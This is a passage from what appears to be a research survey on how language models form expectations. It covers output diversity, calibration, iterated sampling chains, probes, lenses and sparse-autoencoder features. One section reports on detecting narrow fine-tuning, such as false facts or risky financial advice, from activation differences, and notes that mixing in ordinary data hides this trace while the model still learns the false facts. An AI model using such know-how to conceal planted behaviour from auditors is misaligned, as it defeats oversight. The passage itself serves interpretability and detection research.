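The mistakes and favourite metaphors that models from different companies share could come mainly from web text, in which case most would already appear in the base models, or mainly from post-training, in which case most would appear afterwards. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and similarity in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes. The model talkie also suggests this, because it learned from text published before 1931 but wrote listicles after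 post-training in which Claude rated its responses.

Distillation should also pass on a teacher's arbitrary habits, which other models of similar ability would not share. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. This suggests a common origin, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

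Researchers can check for causes more directly when training data are open. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training more generally, researchers could pretrain two models on different text, then post-train one copy of each on one set of examples and a second copy on another set. If copies with the same post-training examples gave more similar answers than copies with the same pretraining text, post-training would be the stronger influence. Researchers would also need to measure how much people's answers agree, as a baseline.

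### Is the variety lost or only hidden?

Narrowing is often what developers want. The base Olmo 3 model got 56% of its attempts at grade-school maths problems right, compared with 93% for Think, so much of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 57–64% remained in maths and 83% on a test of following instructions. On creative writing, a model used as a judge chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

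But less variety makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to the maths problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24%, and Think's by only 0.4%. The same method made every model less accurate on questions built around popular misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Some of the variety survives post-training and appears when a user asks differently. In the table of jokes, even the strongest narrowing leaves the rare joke with a probability of 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for several responses and their probabilities instead of a single response. A typical answer to that request is a varied list. These are the average diversity scores, where 100 is the maximum:

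| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| one response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the responses more varied. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but most of the improvement, especially for jokes, came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities worked about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse.

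*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related failure to post-training. A model might state that a fair coin lands heads half the time, yet answer "heads" on nearly every flip. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* reduces this problem by having the model write a random string and calculate its choice from the string. With DeepSeek-R1, the results were close to true random sampling.

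Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of diversity just by changing how a model is run. Their evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back. This test seems too narrow, since they didn't ask the models for lists or unusual answers.

Still, better prompts may not restore all the lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one casting the model as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas didn't rise reliably. Developers could add such instructions automatically, but they would need to work out whether a user wants variety or just the best answer.

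## Measuring expectations from a model's answers

The cipher tests and relative surprisal both reveal a model's expectations by measuring how it handles carefully chosen text. Other methods try to measure the prior itself, still using only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is to give the model an input with no content.

### Asking about nothing

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. The model assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when ideally it would have split its probability evenly between the two labels.

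To correct for this lean, they divided each label's probability by the probability that label got for the blank, then rescaled the results. Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive". Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is negative. This raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. Corrections like this raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories into four topics without any examples, its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%.

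Part of the lean comes from the training text. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it chose each label correlated with how often that label appears on the web (0.67). But models also favour labels that occur often in the prompt's examples or near the end of them. Reversing the order of two examples cut one model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The 61.8% therefore combines the learned prior with the effects of this particular prompt, and other examples would give a different figure.

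The choice of blank also affects accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." These inputs produce different corrections, so they are not all equally empty. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

Blank inputs such as "N/A" can fail badly when a task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of classifying whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, which makes the model more likely to answer "yes" for a reason unrelated to its prior. Random words also gave misleading corrections. Zhou and colleagues instead averaged the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtracted that average. This method worked best on average across 13 tasks with Google's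 PaLM 2 models. However, if 80% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, the average partly reflects the reviews themselves, and subtracting it removes useful information.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) puts these corrections into a common form. With two labels, each method answers "positive" when

$$\log \frac{p(\text{positive} \mid x)}{p(\text{negative} \mid x)} > c$$

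and the methods differ only in how they choose $c$. Without a correction, $c$ is zero. For the "N/A" prompt it is log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48. Other methods take it from random words or from the average over a batch.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that using a blank input for correction assumes the labels should be equally likely when there is no input. Measuring the prior alone doesn't require this assumption, but it still requires a blank that the model treats as empty.

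### Rare words for likely answers

A separate problem is that a model may give an answer a low probability only because its wording is rare. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

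Their remedy is to divide by the probability of the same answer after a neutral phrase:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{"the answer is:"})}$$

Suppose the model gives "puddle" a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.1% after the neutral phrase, and gives "whirlpool bath" 0.2% and 0.001%. The question has made "puddle" 4 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" is chosen. With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring answers this way raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

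The denominator measures the prior, and it can produce respectable scores by itself. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Holtzman and colleagues chose answers by the denominator alone, without giving the model the question. Two sizes of GPT-3 scored 62.2% and the other two scored 37.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so two of the models evidently always gave one answer and the other two always gave the opposite. When the questions were included, the smallest model scored only 58.5%, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

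Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competing phrases can change a model's answer. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 55% and "puddle" 35%, all other strings share the remaining 10%. Even if every one of them were a synonym for "puddle", that option would total only 45%, still less than "whirlpool bath".

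Listing the options in the prompt shifts probability onto them. When instruction-tuned models also saw two solved examples, competition between phrases could have affected at most 5% of their predictions. For models that did better when they saw the options, dividing by the prior generally reduced accuracy. The division also penalises answers that are correct for many different questions, whose high prior is justified. Dividing by the prior is therefore most useful for base models, and for tests that don't list the options.

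The coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues show how hard it is to distinguish a model's belief about coins from its preference for a word. Some of the models they tested have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", probably because "tails" was rarer in the text used to build the vocabulary. They multiplied the probabilities of the two tokens and varied the prompt, so neither the extra token nor one odd phrasing explains the lean towards heads. But the models may favour the word "heads" without treating coins as biased in any other way.

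### Chains of guesses

Fill-in-the-blank prompts suit a short list of labels, but researchers need a whole distribution to measure what a model expects about a quantity, such as how long men live. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the answer and put it into a new prompt. If GPT-4 answered 80, the next prompt might describe a man of 34.

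In general, the model sees data $d$ and proposes a hypothesis $h$, and the program draws new data from $p(d \mid h)$. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed such chains for learners that follow Bayes' rule and pick each hypothesis with its posterior probability. If the current hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, so is the next one, $h'$:

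$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d) \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) \;=\; p(h')$$

The prior therefore stays the same from one round to the next. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it also approaches the prior from any starting point.

Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 0.8 and hypothesis B has 0.2. The data consist of one digit, which is 1 with probability 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B, and otherwise 0. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 after a 1 and 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 after a 0. The chances of moving to A are then

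$$\text{from A: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$$

$$\text{from B: } 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

If the chain starts from B, the chance of A is 0.60 after one round. After two rounds it is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.75, and after three it is 0.79. Each round reduces the distance to 0.80 to a quarter of what it was.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each topic. For lifespans, film running times, cake baking times and three other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. The full distributions sometimes differed, especially for how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate this because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. The human results were available only as charts, so all these comparisons are by eye.

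A recovered prior should also help predict the model's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with questions about whether proteins switch genes on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions based on the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all possibilities as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the equal one, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger. These results only weakly confirm that the chains found the prior GPT-4 was using.

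They also used chains to elicit predictions that chatbots often refuse to make when asked directly. GPT-4's median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. No comparable human priors exist for these events, so it is hard to tell how well the method worked.

### Whether the answers are samples

When Zhu and Griffiths used the method on coin flips, most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Experiments with people had given similar results, but a prior concentrated at those extremes would be strange for coins. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. If a model just repeats the share of heads it sees, then after 6 heads in 10 flips it predicts 60 in 100. The program then simulates ten flips of a 60% coin, which might give 7 heads, and the next prediction is 70. Eventually all ten flips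 come up heads or all ten come up tails, and the prediction stays at 100 or 0 from then on.

This drift is fast. If $\theta_t$ is the predicted share of heads in round $t$, the quantity $\theta_t(1-\theta_t)$ is largest at one half and zero at either extreme. For a model that repeats what it sees, its average falls by a tenth each round:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{t+1}(1-\theta_{t+1})] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\right)\mathbb{E}[\theta_t(1-\theta_t)]$$

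After 12 rounds, only 28% of it is left. Chains as long as those Zhu and Griffiths used could therefore cluster near the extremes even if the model had no prior about coins.

Varying the starting point distinguishes the two explanations. If a chain consists of genuine samples, its long-run values don't depend on where it started. The copying model, however, ends at all heads in 30% of chains that start from 3 heads in 10, and in 70% of those that start from 7. Cui and Yu varied the start for six models. GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like the copying model. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from any start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low values. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at 100%.

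On life expectancy, all six models gave similar distributions from every starting point, so the method seems much more reliable for lifespans than for coins. Cui and Yu did not retest the original GPT-4, so copying is a likely but unproven explanation for its coin results.

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) extends the approach to models that process more than text. At each step, the model chooses between two candidates that differ in one respect. The method works only if the model chooses candidates in proportion to their plausibility, so that one twice as plausible as the other is chosen two-thirds of the time. If the model always chose the more plausible candidate, the chain would reach a peak of the distribution and stay there, and the samples would not show the distribution's spread.

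*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that chatbots vary their answers in this way. The study asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 stated distributions. When each number came from a separate request, as in a chain, ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution. The test is strict, because 1,000 samples can reveal even modest deviations. Drawing random numbers on request also differs from giving a best guess about a man's lifespan. Even so, researchers can't assume that repeated answers reflect a model's uncertainty.

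The proof also requires the same prior in every round. Falck and colleagues found drifting predictions, which suggest that a model may not have a single consistent prior. *Position* (2026), which reviews the conflicting evidence, notes that the results of such tests can depend on the prompt. It therefore makes sense to vary both the wording and the starting point.

### The year implied by a verb

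Another approach avoids repeated sampling by using a sentence in which the prior determines a single word. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the past forms are less probable than the present and future forms. On average, these five words together received over 90% of the next-word probability.

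They tested 13 base models with known training cutoffs. These are some of the results:

| Model | Training cutoff | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | early 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo-7B | early 2023 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 |

The average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 for an earlier method based on surprisal. Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and one was too late, which fits the delay between events and writing about them, as with Lüshi-1840. The verb test also gave consistent results with six other sentence openings and with twelve sentences in which the verb came before the year.

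Asking base models for the year directly worked much worse than inferring it from their verbs. Across ten prompts, such as the opening of a story set in the current year, the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model gave an average year of 2011, with a spread of 15 years, while its verbs implied 2023. After instruction tuning, the model answered 2023 every time.

To find out what instruction tuning had taught the model, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the tuning examples. When they removed all examples containing years, the tuned model consistently answered 2021. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly the same amount. So instruction tuning taught the model to answer consistently, and the years in the examples largely determined its answer.

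The stated and implied years agree after ordinary tuning, but they differ when someone tries to change them. Van Adrichem and colleagues tuned a version of the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the current year, then tested it with 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt.

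Changing the weights didn't solve the problem either. After tuning on examples with every year moved forward by 200, the model gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Editing the weights that link years to verb tenses moved the implied year to 2223, but the model still gave the year as 2022.

Asking a chatbot what year it is mostly measures what post-training and the system prompt have supplied. Its verb tenses are better evidence of what it learned from pretraining. A model that states the date correctly may still write about last year as if it were the future. Size seems to help, but unevenly. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the newer models tested, and the 9-billion-weight version both stated the requested year every time, but the larger model's verbs matched that year in 53.3% of cases and the smaller model's in only 1.1%.

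## Reading expectations from internal states with probes and lenses

Verb tenses reveal which year a model expects, but most expectations are harder to detect in the output, so researchers also examine the hidden states. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The procedure has four steps:

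1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word's part of speech.
2. Run the model on the sentences and save each word's hidden state at one layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state, without changing the model's own weights.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences it hasn't seen.

A linear probe gives each label a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

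$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Each row of $A$ is a direction for one label, so a linear probe succeeds when such directions separate the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. The probe was right 97.2% of the time.

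The probe's success doesn't show that ELMo uses parts of speech, because the hidden state for "dog" probably reveals the word itself, and the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. A model can also store information that doesn't affect its answer. In the study of altered animals, a probe read the number of legs with 95% accuracy while the models got the number wrong.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a property is absent either, as we saw with superposition. The model may also store the property at a different layer or token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes to recover earlier tokens from the last token of a name, such as "Star" from the hidden state for "Wars". In Llama 2, information about the earlier tokens, and even about the current one, became harder to recover around the tenth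 layer. They suspect that the model had merged the tokens into a single representation of the whole name. A researcher who probed only that layer for the word "Star" could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information.

### Control tasks with random labels

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

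$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Non-linear probes are still useful for properties that a linear probe would miss, but they need to be small. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made the probe much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy.

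Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because the word is easier to identify from it.

Tests with random labels can also mislead. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe compared, although it was the most selective on another test in the same study. The measure is valid only if the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, but a hidden state that identifies words clearly makes it easier for any probe to memorise the labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

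The control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one.

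### Changing a direction and watching the output

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can remove it from the hidden state and let the remaining layers run. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to a length of one, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "is a musician" was the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state (2, 1) had a reading of 2.0. Removing the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero. If the model then stops naming instruments but still answers other questions normally, it was probably using that direction. Researchers can instead add a multiple of $d$, called steering. Merullo and colleagues' causality score is a related test based on edits to a subject's hidden state.

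Experiments that push a model's internal state along a direction, or remove that direction, provide better evidence that the model uses the information encoded there than a probe's accuracy does. But a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a network, so researchers need to compare its effect with the effects of equally large pushes in other directions. And if removing a direction changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

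### Watching a prediction form

A probe needs labels that someone has chosen in advance. The logit lens needs none, because it reads hidden states with the model's own output layer. It relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds an update $F$ to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell) + F_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}) + \cdots$$

The logit lens drops all the updates after layer $\ell$ and calculates the scores at once:

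$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W^{\top}$$

Here $W$ contains the output layer's token vectors, and Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before them.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers often produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, and the last layers refined them. For example, after "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", GPT-2's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion".

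The post also gives an example of information that the lens misses for most of the network. A passage began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that did not look like a prediction of it.

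Other models exposed a more basic weakness. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had read. In GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. They measured this by averaging the probabilities over many texts and comparing the lens's average $q$ with the model's final average $p$:

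$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The result was 4 to 5 bits for most layers, so the lens typically gave a token 16 to 32 times less probability than the model finally did. On the same measure, the final predictions of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion weights differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. We therefore can't treat the lens's predictions as beliefs that the model revises layer by layer.

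Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state into the form that the output layer expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average effect of the skipped layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for differences in how layers represent the same thing. Suppose the output layer reads "cat" from the first number in a hidden state and "dog" from the second, but a middle layer stores its evidence for "cat" in the second. The logit lens would read the hidden state (0, 2) as "dog". A matrix that swaps the two numbers gives (2, 0), which the output layer correctly reads as "cat".

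Belrose and colleagues trained each translation to match the model's own final prediction rather than the actual next word, so training did not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower surprisal in every model family they tested. Removing the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chatbot built from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself, which suggests that post-training changed little about how hidden states relate to tokens.

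The translation might learn an association, such as "Eiffel" with "Tower", that the model makes only in later layers. So a good match with the final prediction doesn't prove that the model had already reached it in the middle layers.

Both lenses can describe a hidden state only as a list of tokens, so they favour concepts that have their own token. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Even if the model represents the whole word as a unit, neither lens can show it as one. The same problem applies to the seahorse emoji. Because both lenses read a hidden state as a prediction of the next token, they can also easily miss information that the model will need only several words later.

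### Features for known and unknown names

Finding out whether a model had any relevant knowledge is more useful than reading a wrong answer from its hidden state. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such knowledge in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

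They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four kinds of name, and in the smaller model they appeared around the ninth layer. One was active for "Michael Jordan", and another for both the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the features for unknown names were more active and those for known names were less active, as expected.

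The features also affected behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer almost every time. Altering the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature instead made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors added to strengthen the features were about twice as long as a typical hidden state, which is far outside normal operation.

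The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusals to an existing representation of whether a name is familiar. Attention is part of the mechanism, since strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, including in the heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

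The models were much worse at reporting this familiarity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the models whether they were sure they knew an unknown name, the models favoured "yes", and strengthening the features shifted the answer only slightly.

A model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. In a chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that helped predict errors before the model began its answer. This feature was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it could flag questions for checking but would miss many errors.

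Such detectors may also depend on the language they were trained on. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from hidden states, attention and token probabilities in six models, using the same 772 questions in English and Arabic. For every model, detectors trained in one language did worse in the other, though the drop was smaller for models with broad multilingual training.

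### How a familiar name can cause an invention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who train a replacement model in which more interpretable components replace parts of the original network. A graph then shows which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt.

The graphs suggest that refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks Haiku something, and an unfamiliar name strengthens their activity. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". When they asked about the made-up Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed the group, and Haiku apologised. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named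 a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several known-name features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Haiku declined. Haiku declined without any suppression when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

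As a made-up example, suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 1 and the model declines whenever it stays above 0.5. Jordan's name subtracts 0.9 and Batkin's subtracts nothing. If Karpathy's name subtracts 0.6, the signal drops to 0.4 and the model answers, even if it has stored none of Karpathy's papers. Once it has started to answer, a well-known paper from the right field is the most plausible continuation. Some of the false references that Smith and colleagues collected may have arisen this way, since models often recognise a topic without having stored much of its literature.

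The circuit is only a partial explanation. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the successful experiments needed much stronger activations than normal prompts produce.

Later, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extended the work on Gemma beyond English and found recognition features that several languages share, spread over layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, steering these features still worked even though the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features therefore seem to track whether the model recognises something rather than whether its information is right.

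### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

Recognition features reflect expectations from pretraining. To find expectations that a model has acquired more recently, researchers can compare its hidden states before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

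$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text sample, $j$ is the token's position and $h_j$ is its hidden state in the middle layer. They read the difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt of repeated words and records the model's next word. They also used the difference to steer the tuned model, and they call this combination the activation difference lens.

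The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The top words included "Culinary" for a model trained on false baking tips, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. Steering made the financial model answer a request for a joke with investment tips. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only number sequences, and its top words included "cat" and "kitty".

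Minder and colleagues tested 33 such models, built from seven existing ones with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave GPT-5 the lens's results and let it send each model five prompts. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the lens, it did so in 39%, even with fifty prompts. It found most of the specific details in 30% of cases with the lens and 1% without.

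This is probably because every fine-tuning document had the same subject. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to a new text being about baking. If every document is about baking, raising that probability to 99% cuts the surprisal of the subject from 4.6 to 0.01 nats. The model then assigns baking a high probability before it reads any of the text, which is a prior in the sense used throughout this report. On ordinary text, where perhaps one document in a hundred is about baking, the same prior would greatly increase the average surprisal of the subject.

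To check this, Minder and colleagues replaced the tuned model's hidden state along the difference direction with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the new expectation had been making them worse at predicting that text. In Gemma 3 1B, loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it also rose when they replaced values along comparison directions, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's hidden states more generally.

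Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 on the chosen subject reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned most of the false facts, while Llama 3.2 1B learned them less well. A model without a readable trace may therefore still have learned something new.

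Broad training left little detectable trace in models' internal states. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training, though they had to use a public dataset in place of the companies' private ones. Models fine-tuned on varied questions about medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with a faint trace that sometimes revealed the subject of their training.

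This method is therefore good at detecting a single subject that a model expects everywhere, if researchers have the weights from before and after. It is poorly suited to most expectations that post-training creates. A chatbot that always tells the same joke about coffee has a strong prior, but only when someone asks for a joke, so the prior would barely show up in an average over random web pages.

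## Finding missing concepts with feature dictionaries and verbal explanations

A list of all the concepts a model has would help in finding the missing ones, but probes and lenses can't produce one. Sparse autoencoders, such as those that revealed the features for known and unknown names, come closer because they learn their own dictionary of features. A newer method has a language model describe the hidden states in ordinary sentences. Both methods can miss concepts that the model has.

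### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The autoencoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is on a hidden state $h$, then adds up the entries' directions in those proportions:

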